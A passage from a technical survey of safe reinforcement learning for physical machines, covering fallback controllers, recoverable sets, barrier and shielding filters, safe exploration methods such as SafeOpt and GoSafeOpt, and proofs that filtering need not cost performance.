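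A tighter deadline leaves fewer recoverable states. Adhikary and Dey designed controllers for a simulated inverted pendulum at several sampling periods (the time between control actions). They found usable controllers for eight sampling periods, from 20 to 240 milliseconds, with a deadline of 2.5 seconds, but for only three with a deadline of 2 seconds. With 1 second, the ellipsoids of recoverable states were too small to be useful. They keep all the usable controllers and switch to one whose ellipsoid contains the current state. Together the ellipsoids cover more states than any single one, and the slower controllers save computing time.

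All these guarantees apply to the linear model. The real machine may behave differently far from the equilibrium, so designers also have to keep the ellipsoid within the region where the linear model is accurate.

### A stronger controller outside the terminal safe set

The ellipsoid method uses one controller for two jobs. Near the equilibrium, the controller has to hold the machine in place, which limits the choice of gain. Further out it only has to bring the machine back, and it may use the actuators' full strength. van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, therefore use a separate controller for each job. The holding controller π_hold works inside T, an expanding controller π_exp works further away, and a function η blends them:

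$$\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(x) = (1 - \eta(x))\, \pi_{\mathrm{exp}}(x) + \eta(x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{hold}}(x), \qquad \eta(x) = 1 \text{ inside } T$$

This is safe because only the holding controller acts inside T, and it keeps the machine there. Any state from which the combined policy reaches T in time without breaking a constraint is therefore recoverable, whatever the expanding controller is, so that controller needs no separate proof. If it is badly chosen, few states outside T will pass the filter's rollout, and in the worst case R shrinks to T.

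The blend has to be smooth because a backup barrier filter must calculate how the predicted path changes with the present state. A shielding filter only simulates the path, so it would also work with an abrupt switch. Bastani's fallback for the cart with a pole already used the same division of labour between a neural network and a linear controller. Van Wijk and colleagues extend it, with a proof, to backup barrier functions.

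The tests used a cart like the one above, with two-second rollouts. One expanding controller had 30 times the gain of the holding controller, with its output capped at the actuator's limit. Another approximated the fastest possible return, which is to accelerate fully towards the middle and then brake fully. Both recovered from many more states than the holding controller alone. In the example with the 2 m track, the fastest return would bring the cart back to the middle from every state in V within four seconds.

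In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to land in a narrow space between two walls. The barrier filter with a single controller kept it far from the goal. The quadrotor got much closer with a separate expanding controller, but it landed only with a version that also adjusted its gains in flight.

van Wijk and colleagues assume exact dynamics and no disturbances in these tests. With a learned model, a gain 30 times higher could widen the tube so much that fewer states are recoverable than with a gentler controller.

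### Polynomial sets for nonlinear systems

An ellipsoid around an equilibrium may cover only a small part of V if the dynamics are nonlinear or the constraints have an awkward shape. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from a small T and calculate a larger one whose shape a polynomial describes. Like the funnels of Majumdar and Tedrake, their sets change over time:

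$$S_t = \{x : q(t, x) \le \gamma\}, \qquad 0 \le t \le H$$

Unlike those funnels, the sets run backwards from T, and Chun and colleagues look for as many starting states as possible. The computer chooses the polynomial q and a polynomial controller k to solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q,\,k} \quad & \operatorname{volume}(S_0) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \dot{q}(t, x) \le 0 \text{ under } k, \text{ for every } x \in S_t, \\
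& S_H \subseteq T \subseteq S_0 \subseteq C, \\
& S_t \subseteq S_0 \text{ for every } t, \\
& k(x) \text{ within the actuators' limits for every } x \in S_t.
\end{aligned}$$

Because q cannot increase, a machine that starts in S₀ is in S_t after time t and reaches T by time H. The sets in between all lie inside S₀, so the machine stays in S₀ until it reaches T. The original controller then keeps it in T. S₀ is therefore invariant under the combination of the two controllers and can serve as a larger terminal safe set. The filter can then use rollouts to recover from states outside S₀ as well.

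As in the funnel calculation, the computer checks the inequalities with sums of squares and alternately improves q and the controller, so the set it finds may not be the largest possible.

One example is a cart that drives towards a wall and can accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s². The original fallback accelerates away from the wall at full strength. With the larger terminal set T, the filter lets the cart follow its task controller for longer before it steps in. Part of this gain makes up for short rollouts. The original T is so far from the wall that, at 1 m/s, a two-second rollout reaches it only if the cart starts at least 2 m from the wall, even though the cart can stop in 0.5 m. With a 3.5-second rollout, the original fallback would also recover from 0.5 m, the shortest distance from which any fallback could recover at that speed. The designer can therefore use computing time either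 in advance, to find a larger T, or while the machine runs, for longer rollouts.

In the second example, a quadrotor with four state variables, the task controller remained active only slightly longer. Chun and colleagues do not say how much larger the recoverable sets became. They also replace the sine in the quadrotor's equations with a cubic polynomial, so the certificate applies to the approximate dynamics.

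The calculation also requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. To test whether a polynomial of degree six in five variables is a sum of squares, a solver needs a matrix with 56 rows. For 13 variables, such as 12 states and time, the matrix has 560 rows. This growth is slower than in grid-based methods, but Chun and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### The best possible fallback

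Hamilton-Jacobi reachability doesn't restrict the shape of the set or the form of the controller. It calculates how much margin the best possible policy could preserve from each state. In discrete time, the calculation starts with the present margin h(x) and looks one step further ahead in each round:

$$J_0(x) = h(x), \qquad J_{k+1}(x) = \min\left\{h(x),\; \max_u \min_{w \in W} J_k(f(x, u, w))\right\}$$

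J_k(x) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if the controller chooses the best actions and the disturbances are as unfavourable as possible. The values can only fall from one round to the next. If J is their limit, V contains exactly the states with J(x) ≥ 0, and the best fallback takes the action

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_u \min_{w \in W} J(f(x, u, w)).$$

For the car driving towards a wall, J₀ is the distance d to the wall. After enough rounds, J is d − v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the strongest possible deceleration. This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop. The fallback needs no terminal safe set because J covers all future times, and it recovers from every state where recovery is possible.

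The computer has to store J for every point of a grid over the state space. A grid with 200 points per variable has 40,000 points for two variables, 8 million for three, and about 10²³ for a quadrotor with ten. The grid also introduces small numerical errors. According to *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026), these methods converge to the largest recoverable set but scale poorly, while a rollout of a single fallback scales well but generally recovers from fewer states. In practice, the exact method is most useful for systems with few variables and as a benchmark for other methods.

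### Training the fallback in advance

Reinforcement learning can produce a fallback for larger systems without a grid. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, first design a small ellipsoid T and a linear controller that provably holds the machine inside it. They then train a neural network to bring the machine to T from elsewhere, in simulation and before the task policy starts to learn. The network's score in each attempt is

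$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \beta^N & \text{if the machine reaches } T \text{ after } N \text{ steps without leaving } C, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where β is slightly below 1. If β is 0.98, an arrival after 25 steps scores 0.60 and one after 50 steps scores 0.36. The training therefore favours policies that arrive safely and soon. A policy that arrives as early as possible from every state also arrives within the filter's time limit whenever any policy could. Perfect training would thus give the largest R for the chosen T and time limit. To make learning easier, the training starts with states close to T and moves outwards as the network succeeds more often.

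As with the expanding controller, nobody has to prove that the network works everywhere, because the filter checks each escape with a rollout. If training fails, the network recovers from fewer states, but the system is no less safe. After this training, the network stays fixed while the task policy learns.

Yun and colleagues compared the trained fallbacks with hand-designed ones in two simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle follows a winding path but must stay within 1.8 m of the middle of its lane. The hand-designed fallback is the same linear controller that works inside T. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables follows a vertical loop but must stay below a ceiling that is lower than the top of the loop. The hand-designed fallback for this task is a more elaborate controller that slows the quadrotor and steers it back to a hover.

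| Measure | Hand-designed fallback | Trained fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: states recovered within 1 s | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| Vehicle: typical distance from the intended path | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: sampled states recovered within 2 s | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: sampled states near the ceiling recovered within 2 s | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: typical distance from the intended path | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

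The distances show how much the larger set helped the task policy. The comparison is unusually clean because only the fallback changed. None of the 10,000 test runs with each fallback broke a constraint. The vehicle's percentages are measured over a region that includes states from which no policy could recover, so even a perfect fallback would score less than 100. The quadrotor's percentages are measured over states that the researchers sampled mostly around flights of an unprotected task policy, not over the whole state space.

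Yun and colleagues also tested how close a trained fallback for the vehicle came to the best possible one. They trained a new network with a three-second time limit and compared it with a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. The network recovered from 98.18 per cent of the grid points from which recovery is possible. The grid covered only position and heading, with speed fixed at 5 m/s. The fallback in the table had only one second to reach T, so the figure does not describe the set that constrained the task policy as it learned. They could not make the same comparison for the quadrotor because a grid over ten variables is too large.

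Training was fairly quick, taking 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the quadrotor on one graphics processor. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on either side of the quadrotor, they designed a new T and trained a new network, which took 43 minutes. A machine that meets unfamiliar obstacles could not do this at short notice. The guarantee also assumes exact dynamics without disturbances.

### Why several fallbacks recover from more states than one

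A single trained network can also fail in states from which a simpler controller would recover. In the vehicle task, the trained fallback recovered from 99.08 per cent of the grid points from which the hand-designed one recovered. A filter that kept both fallbacks would have recovered from all of those points.

This works because the union of recoverable sets is controlled invariant. Let R₁, …, R_m be the recoverable sets of m fallbacks:

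$$x \in R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_m \;\Rightarrow\; x \in R_i \text{ for some } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi_i(x), w) \in R_i \subseteq R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_m$$

Each set is invariant under its own fallback, so the machine never has to leave the union. A shielding filter can simulate all the fallbacks after a proposed action and allow the action if at least one succeeds. If none succeeds, the machine follows a fallback that succeeded at the previous check. The filter needs up to m rollouts per step, one for each fallback, but it can run them in parallel.

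Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the next lane is clear. One fallback brakes at 8 m/s². Another holds the car's speed and accelerates sideways at 6 m/s² until the car has moved 3 m, which takes one second. Ignoring the time the car needs to straighten out, the distances are:

| Speed | Braking | Swerving | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 10 m | 6.25 m |
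| 16 m/s | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 30 m | 30 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to the speed. Braking therefore needs less distance below 16 m/s, and swerving needs less above it. With both fallbacks, a learner may come 5 m closer to the obstacle at 20 m/s than with braking alone, and 3.75 m closer at 10 m/s than with swerving alone. If the next lane is occupied, the swerve fails its rollout, but the car can still brake.

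The union can still be smaller than V. If the tyres could deliver both accelerations at once, 10 m/s² in total, the car could brake while swerving. At 20 m/s, it would then travel only 16 m before clearing the obstacle. This combined manoeuvre could save a car 18 m away, but neither fallback can.

### Combining fallbacks in one smooth filter

A filter that picks one fallback at a time can make the machine's actions change abruptly when the filter switches fallbacks. Barrier filters avoid these jumps, but imposing the conditions for every fallback at once would confine the machine to the intersection of the recoverable sets, which is smaller than any one of them. SafeSpace solves this by relaxing the conditions for fallbacks that the machine does not currently need.

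For each set j, let h_j measure the room that is left in state x, and let h_max be the largest of these values. The machine is in the union as long as h_max is at least zero. The filter chooses an action u and an extra number ω ≥ 0 to solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\; \omega \ge 0} \quad & \|u - u_{\mathrm{task}}\|^2 + c\,\omega^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \dot{h}_j + \alpha(h_j) + \omega\, \rho(h_j - h_{\max}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j.
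\end{aligned}$$

Here c is a positive weight, and ρ is zero if its argument is zero and positive otherwise. For the set with the most room, h_j equals h_max, so the extra term vanishes and the ordinary barrier condition applies in full. For the other sets, the filter can raise ω until the condition has no effect. As the machine moves from one set to another, the full condition shifts smoothly to the new set. When the sets come from fallback rollouts, Ong and colleagues apply a relaxed condition of this kind to each point on every predicted path.

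They tested the filter on two simulated spacecraft whose weak actuators make each set small. In one test, a satellite has to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. Each of five fallbacks turns the shield towards a different orientation, one in the centre and four at 40 degrees from it. With all five, the satellite could follow a path around the edge of the permitted region, which it could not do with only one.

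In the other test, a spacecraft orbits the asteroid Bennu with an engine that can accelerate it by at most 0.00025 m/s². It has to avoid a debris field but stay close enough to collect data. Each of four fallbacks brings it into a different circular orbit. Ong and colleagues compared adding fallbacks with adding rollouts, which here look 5,000 seconds ahead. Each change let the spacecraft get closer to the elliptical orbit it was supposed to follow. With both changes, it followed that orbit for much of the mission. Ong and colleagues give no figures for the size of the sets, and the simulations include no disturbances.

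Unlike the union argument, the smooth filter also requires that wherever several sets overlap, a single action satisfies the barrier conditions of all of them. Ong and colleagues call this conjunctive compatibility. They note that it would be enough to require this only of the sets tied for the most room, but even that can fail. Suppose a car is heading for the middle of an obstacle, and one fallback swerves left while the other swerves right. At the last moment when either can succeed, the first requires steering fully left and the second fully right. No single action satisfies both, and a compromise would steer the car straight into the obstacle. A filter that commits to one swerve would still avoid the obstacle, but the steering would change suddenly.

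## Which states can a learner never explore behind a fixed fallback?

A learner behind a shielding filter never visits a state outside the fallback's recoverable set R, so it collects no data there. For a car 25 m from a wall, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² permits speeds of up to 20 m/s, while one that brakes at 5 m/s² permits √(2 × 5 × 25), or 15.8 m/s. If the whole track is 25 m long, a learner with the weaker fallback never learns how the car handles above 15.8 m/s. On a longer track, it can drive at 20 m/s as long as it stays at least 40 m from the wall, and its model may generalize much of what it learns there to states closer to the wall.

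The learner may not reach all of R either. Let D₀ contain only the starting state. Each further step adds the states that the learner can reach with an action the filter permits:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{f(x, u, w) : x \in D_k,\ w \in W,\ f(x, u, w') \in R \text{ for every } w' \in W\}$$

Together these sets contain the states in R that the learner can reach from the start through permitted steps. At the level crossing described earlier, R includes states where the car is standing beyond the tracks. But shielding never lets the car cross, so a learner that starts on the near side gets no data from the far side.

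Near the edge of R, the data also cover fewer actions. At 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall, the filter permits only full braking, even with the stronger fallback, so the learner never sees what any other action does there.

The limit is different for other filters. Gatekeeper can let the learner cross a gap in R if it can verify the whole crossing in advance. With a predictive safety filter, the limit depends on the terminal safe set T, the number of steps in the planned escape and any feedback gains that the engineers fixed.

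Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed limits of this kind in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Under "trusted policy oversight", the learner may take only actions from which a trusted policy should be able to recover, according to a model of the environment. Under "bounded exploration", the learner may take any action within a region where even the worst action would be recoverable or do limited harm.

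Checking each action lets the learner go further. Suppose the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², its fallback brakes at 8 m/s² and the filter checks every half second. At 20 m/s, half a second of full acceleration moves the car 10.4 m forward and raises its stopping distance from 25 m to 28.9 m. At that speed, the learner can therefore explore freely only if it is at least about 39 m from the wall, but it can come as close as 25 m if the filter checks its actions.

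In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), trusted mentors, who may be people or AI policies, do part of the exploring. The agent follows a randomly chosen mentor at random times, but less and less often. It also hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls too low. The agent is meant to learn to perform well without doing anything that all the mentors would avoid.

### How far from safety can a learner go?

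Koller and colleagues tested how the length of the return path affects exploration, using a simulated inverted pendulum with limited motor torque. The state consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The fallback was a fixed linear quadratic regulator, and T was a polygon around the upright position. The state had no other constraints, so only the requirement that the learner be able to return to T kept the pendulum from falling.

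The learner began with the 25 measurements from T described earlier. It had no task except to learn the dynamics. In the first test it could place the pendulum in any state before each of 300 iterations. It looked for the state and action whose outcome its model was least sure of:

$$\max_{x,\,u} \; \sum_j \sigma_j(x, u) \quad \text{subject to a verified return to } T \text{ in } N \text{ steps, starting with } u$$

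Here σ_j is the model's uncertainty about the j-th state variable after the action, and the return uses the ellipsoids and fixed gains described earlier. Koller and colleagues tried return paths of one to five steps. They measured success by mutual information, the amount by which the samples reduce uncertainty about the unknown part of the dynamics, so a sample very similar to earlier ones adds little.

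With a one-step return, the learner could go only one step outside T. Its samples clustered around the upright position, and its information gain soon levelled off. With four steps, it explored a much larger part of the state space and learned the most. With five steps, it was too cautious, because the predicted uncertainty grew so much along the path that the last ellipsoid would fit inside T only if the pendulum started closer in.

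If the model were exact, a longer return could add recoverable states but never remove any, because a pendulum that arrived early could stay in T. With an uncertain model, every extra step also enlarges the ellipsoids. The best length therefore changes as the learner collects data. Longer returns yielded less information than shorter ones at first, but more once the model had improved. Koller and colleagues suggest adjusting the length during operation, for example by increasing it when the current length stops yielding new information.

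In the second test, the pendulum started in T and ran for 200 iterations without resets, so the learner had to travel to each state it wanted to sample. Four steps again worked best, with five slightly behind. Three steps had done about as well as four after 50 iterations, but clearly worse after 200.

Koller and colleagues repeated this test with a learner that also planned a separate exploratory path five steps ahead, which had to share its first action with the return path. This greatly increased the information gained at every return length except one step. With such a short return path, the learner probably had little uncertain territory within reach.

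Four steps were also best in the 2018 version of the experiment, where Koller and colleagues derived the fallback regulator from the learner's inaccurate starting model. The ranking therefore did not depend on designing the fallback from the true equations, although they still used the true dynamics to choose T. In both versions, they set the width of the model's error bounds to a fixed value instead of the more cautious one their theory requires, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

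### A cart that must not run off its rail

In the other experiment, a cart has to move along a rail from −2 to 2.6 without letting the pole it carries hit the floor. The rail ends at 3.0, so the cart can overshoot by at most 0.4. The learner had eight episodes of 50 steps each and updated its model between episodes. Koller and colleagues repeated every setting six times.

The experiment compared learners with and without a verified two-step return path. Both planned the task some steps ahead, and the learner without a return path tried to stay within the limits with a given probability at each step. The experiment measured performance as the squared distance to the goal in the last episode, averaged over successful runs.

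| Task plan | Failures without return path | Failures with return path | Cost without return path | Cost with return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With eight episodes and six repetitions, each percentage covers 48 runs, so the learner without a return path failed in 42, 5 and 9 of them. Koller and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. A short plan does not account for the later consequences of an action. With a long plan, the solver sometimes finds no solution, which leaves the cart without a fallback.

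The return path prevented all these failures, but the learner also needed to plan the task far enough ahead. With a task plan of 15 steps, the safe learner's cost was only about 7 per cent higher. When the learner relied on the return path alone, it found no reasonable strategy.

A longer return path did not clearly help here. Performance improved fairly steadily from episode to episode with one or two steps but fluctuated more with three or four, possibly because the cart could attempt more aggressive manoeuvres and then had to recover from them.

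A learner can also miss states that its fallback would permit. In Koller and colleagues' toy example with the whole numbers, the filter keeps the system at 0 forever, so it never visits the safe state +1, one step away. A better fallback would make no difference, because every permitted state is already recoverable. Occasional random proposals would be enough to move the system off 0, because some of them would be +1.

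### Exploration that can be undone

A fallback can keep a machine safe in a place from which it can't continue exploring. For example, a rover can stand indefinitely at the bottom of a crater that is too steep to climb out of. If T contains every state in which the rover stands still, the filter will let it drive in.

Most exploration methods favour states that the learner has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. This is false for a machine that can break or get stuck, so *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires exploration to be reversible.

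In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, someone may recall the learner at a random time τ, after which it must return to its home state s₀. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if a return policy exists for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{the return policy reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_\tau)\right] \ge \delta.$$

The average covers the learner's uncertainty about how the environment works, where exploration will take it and when the recall will come. The learner must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose a robot can drop onto a ledge with two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap, and it has no idea which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any return policy chosen in advance has only a 50% chance of success.

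With probabilities of this kind, the risk depends on how often the learner visits each state, so a list of safe states is not enough. If a step carries a 1 per cent chance of no return, taking it once is acceptable at δ = 0.9, but taking it 20 times carries a risk of 18 per cent. The recoverable set R covers the worst case, so repeated visits add no risk as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

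Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They instead subtract a penalty for every transition the learner is unsure of, which gives a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. As a result, the learner rejects some safe exploration.

They also criticise earlier methods, including that of Hans and colleagues, for judging safety from the best estimate of the dynamics and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is.

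One experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using satellite height data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration method soon drove it into a crater, where it got stuck. So did a method that required a return probability of 0.98 but calculated it from average transition probabilities.

At a safety level of 0.98, Moldovan and Abbeel's method reduced uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much as ordinary exploration did over 15,000 steps. The factor was 3.9 at a level of 0.90 and 11 at 0.70. At a level of 1, the rover could not explore at all. These figures come from a single stretch of terrain, but safe exploration also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. Limiting exploration can therefore help a learner discover more in environments with traps.

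Designers of a fallback should check whether the machine can leave T again. They could also define T as the home base, but a rover would then need a verified route back from everywhere it goes, which would shrink R.

### Exploring controllers instead of states

SafeOpt, a 2015 method, limits which controllers a learner may try. It has no fallback and never interrupts a run, so every controller it tries must be safe on its own. The controllers differ only in a few parameters a, such as the gains of a robot arm. Engineers supply at least one safe setting to start with. Each experiment runs one setting and measures its reward and its safety margin g(a), which is negative if the run breaks a constraint.

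SafeOpt assumes that similar settings have similar margins. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, one safe experiment can show that its neighbours are safe too. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, use this to define the safely reachable set for their own version, CoLSafe. With a single constraint, the settings that the learner can add to a set S are given by

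$$\mathrm{Reach}(S) = S \cup \{a : g(a') - 2\bar{\beta} - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0 \text{ for some } a' \in S\}$$

where β̄ is the largest error that the algorithm accepts in its estimate of g. The safely reachable set is what results from applying this rule to the initial settings again and again until nothing new appears.

If L is 2 and β̄ is 0.1, a setting with a margin of 1 lets the learner reach every setting within a distance of 0.4. Expansion stops where the margin falls to 0.2, so the learner can't cross a stretch of settings with smaller margins, even if all of them are safe.

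With probability at least 1 − δ, CoLSafe never tries an unsafe setting, stops after a finite number of experiments, and returns a setting whose reward is within 2β̄ of the best in the safely reachable set. The guarantee does not cover settings outside that set, even if their rewards are higher.

The estimation method affects how far the learner can explore. SafeOpt estimates rewards and margins with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows steeply with the number of experiments. CoLSafe takes a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is much faster, but its error bound never falls below Lλ, where λ is the radius of the neighbourhood it averages over. A smaller radius gives a finer estimate but requires more experiments.

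In a simulation of a robot arm with two parameters to tune, CoLSafe's safe set had stopped growing by the 60th experiment. SafeOpt's safe set grew more slowly but ended up larger. By the last of 410 experiments, SafeOpt needed about an hour to choose the next setting, and CoLSafe needed 12.3 seconds. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the parameters chosen for both algorithms. CoLSafe caused no failures in their tests on a real arm.

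According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), these methods can handle only a few parameters and typically treat each run as a single trial rather than as a sequence of states and decisions. SafeOpt also requires a bound on how irregular the unknown functions can be, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that it is unclear how to obtain this bound reliably.

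### Crossing to a separate safe region

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and the parameter a is how many metres it moves to the right, with negative values for the left. Moving at least 2 m either way is safe, and moving less causes a collision. If SafeOpt starts with a = −3, it can explore the settings on the left but will never try the right, even if that route is much faster.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) treats this as a general limit, since an algorithm can't discover a separate safe region if getting there means running policies that may be unsafe. But a learner can run such a policy if a fallback is ready to interrupt it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to extend SafeOpt. Its algorithm first explores safe settings from the usual starting state, then learns which other states those settings are safe from, and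 finally tries settings outside the known region. It has to divide the state space into a grid, so it becomes impractical beyond about three state variables.

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by collecting fallbacks during runs. Whenever a run with a safe setting passes through a state, the algorithm records the state and the setting. That setting is then a valid fallback from that state, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller.

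Once the algorithm has explored the first region, it tries the setting it is least certain about outside that region. At each check it looks for a recorded setting a_s and state x_s that satisfy

$$\underline{g}(a_s) \ge L_x\left(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\right)$$

where g̲(a_s) is a cautious estimate of the recorded setting's margin, L_x limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no pair qualifies, the algorithm switches to the recorded setting with the most margin to spare. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe, and the algorithm explores the region around it in the same way as the first.

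Suppose a recorded run kept at least 0.5 m from a wall, the margin changes by at most 1 m per metre, and the arm can move 0.1 m between measurements. A new run may then stray up to 0.4 m from the recorded state. The algorithm can try a very different controller, but the physical path has to stay close to recorded states. In the car example, a swerve to the right would soon take the car too far from the states recorded on the left, so the algorithm would probably abort it. The method works better when very different settings produce similar movements, as they can with a robot arm.

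Sukhija and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with six state variables and two parameters. In 20 runs of 200 experiments each, SafeOpt stayed in its first region and barely improved on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best reward found by exhaustive search. On average, 100 per cent of SafeOpt's experiments were safe, compared with 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's, or roughly four violations in 4,000 experiments.

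The violations occurred while the algorithm explored a region in small steps, as SafeOpt does, and not during the risky search. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. Wider error bounds could have prevented the violations but would have slowed learning.

In a second simulated task, with seven state variables and four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no violations. A method that discourages unsafe experiments without ruling them out performed about as well but caused more than 15 violations on average.

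GoSafeOpt ran three trials of 50 experiments each, without a collision, on a real robot arm that had to follow a path near a wall. Its fallback took over when the arm came too close to the wall. The best controller it found was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's and tracked the path more accurately. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the trials are evidence that the fallback works on hardware, but not that the algorithm moved from one safe region to another.

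Like SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt guarantees only that all experiments together will be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee also assumes limits on how fast the margin changes and how far the machine can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the algorithm's settings, then refined most of the settings in careful experiments on the arm. If the limits are too optimistic, the fallback may take over too late. This danger is greatest when the algorithm searches for new regions, because it then deliberately runs controllers that are not known to be safe.

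## Does training behind a fallback help or harm what is learned?

Training behind a filter can limit how well a learner performs, but it does not have to. If the filter never changes and blocks only unsafe actions, the best policy an algorithm can learn behind it is as good as the best safe policy. A fixed fallback usually blocks some safe actions too, and how much this hurts performance depends on whether the task needs them. In most experiments, learners trained behind a filter performed as well as or better than those trained without one, provided that the filter stayed in place after training.

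### Why filtering might harm learning

A filter changes the results of the learner's actions, which can mislead an algorithm that learns from those results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that filters that move unsafe actions into the safe set generally disrupt Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. They also found that a simple change to the method solves the problem.

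Adding the filter only after training also causes problems. The policy may keep proposing an action that the filter blocks, so the machine jerks back and forth at the edge of the permitted region, an effect called chattering. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent acts suboptimally because the filtered environment differs from the one it trained in. In the experiments of *FAITH* (2026), the return (the total reward in a run) fell when the policy did not train through the filter.

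### The best policy behind a perfect filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that filtering need not cost any performance in the long run. They call an action safe if it keeps the machine inside the largest recoverable set V whatever the disturbances do:

$$A_{\mathrm{safe}}(x) = \{u : f(x, u, w) \in V \text{ for every } w \in W\}$$

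A perfect filter turns every proposal a into a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x, a) \in A_{\mathrm{safe}}(x) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x, a) = a \text{ if } a \in A_{\mathrm{safe}}(x)$$

Let G(x) be the greatest return that a learner behind this filter can expect from state x. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ below 1 for each step. If r is the reward for a single step, G satisfies

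$$G(x) = \max_{a} \left\{ r(x, \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x, a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(f(x, \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x, a), w))\right] \right\}.$$

For a learner that knows which actions are safe and chooses only among those, the greatest return satisfies

$$G_{\mathrm{safe}}(x) = \max_{u \in A_{\mathrm{safe}}(x)} \left\{ r(x, u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[G_{\mathrm{safe}}(f(x, u, w))\right] \right\}.$$

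The filter maps the set of all possible proposals a onto the set of safe actions, so the two equations are the same. If the largest difference between two solutions were D, the right-hand sides would differ by at most γD, so D must be zero. The equation therefore has only one solution, and G and G_safe are equal.

Suppose that in some state accelerating would earn a reward of 5 but is unsafe, while holding speed earns 3 and braking earns 1. The filter replaces unsafe actions with braking, so proposing to accelerate earns only 1. Ignoring later rewards, the learner does best to hold its speed, as it would if it knew the safety rule. The optimum is the same whichever safe action the filter substitutes.

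The result also holds for near-optimal policies. If a policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible with that filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter runs during deployment.

The proof needs every training episode to start in V, because no policy can guarantee safety from anywhere else. Rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, since the equations describe one fixed environment. The learning algorithm must converge in ordinary environments of this kind. The extended version of the paper (2025) adds that the algorithm's conditions for convergence, such as trying enough actions in enough states, must also hold with the filter in place. The theorem does not give a speed of learning, so it leaves open whether a filtered learner takes longer to reach the optimum.

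### What changes with an imperfect fallback

The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect, because a filter with a fixed fallback usually protects the smaller set R instead of V. Oh and colleagues prove only the perfect case, but the same argument seems to apply to R. A shielding filter permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the machine in R, so the equations still match if R replaces V. The best policy an algorithm can then learn, however long it trains, is the best one that never leaves R.

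How much this reduces the learner's reward depends on the task. Suppose a car's tyres can deliver 8 m/s² of braking, and the learner earns a reward only if the car passes a marker 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s or more. A fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² allows up to 21.9 m/s at the marker, so the learner can earn the reward. A fallback that brakes at 5 m/s² allows only 17.3 m/s, so the learner earns nothing however long it trains. If the reward were proportional to the car's speed at the marker, the learner would lose only about a fifth of it with the weaker fallback. It would lose nothing if the task kept the car far from the wall.

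A barrier filter also alters some actions that would keep the machine in R, so the learner has even fewer policies to choose from. The theorem applies to Gatekeeper only if the state includes the path Gatekeeper last verified.

### Tests with simulated robots

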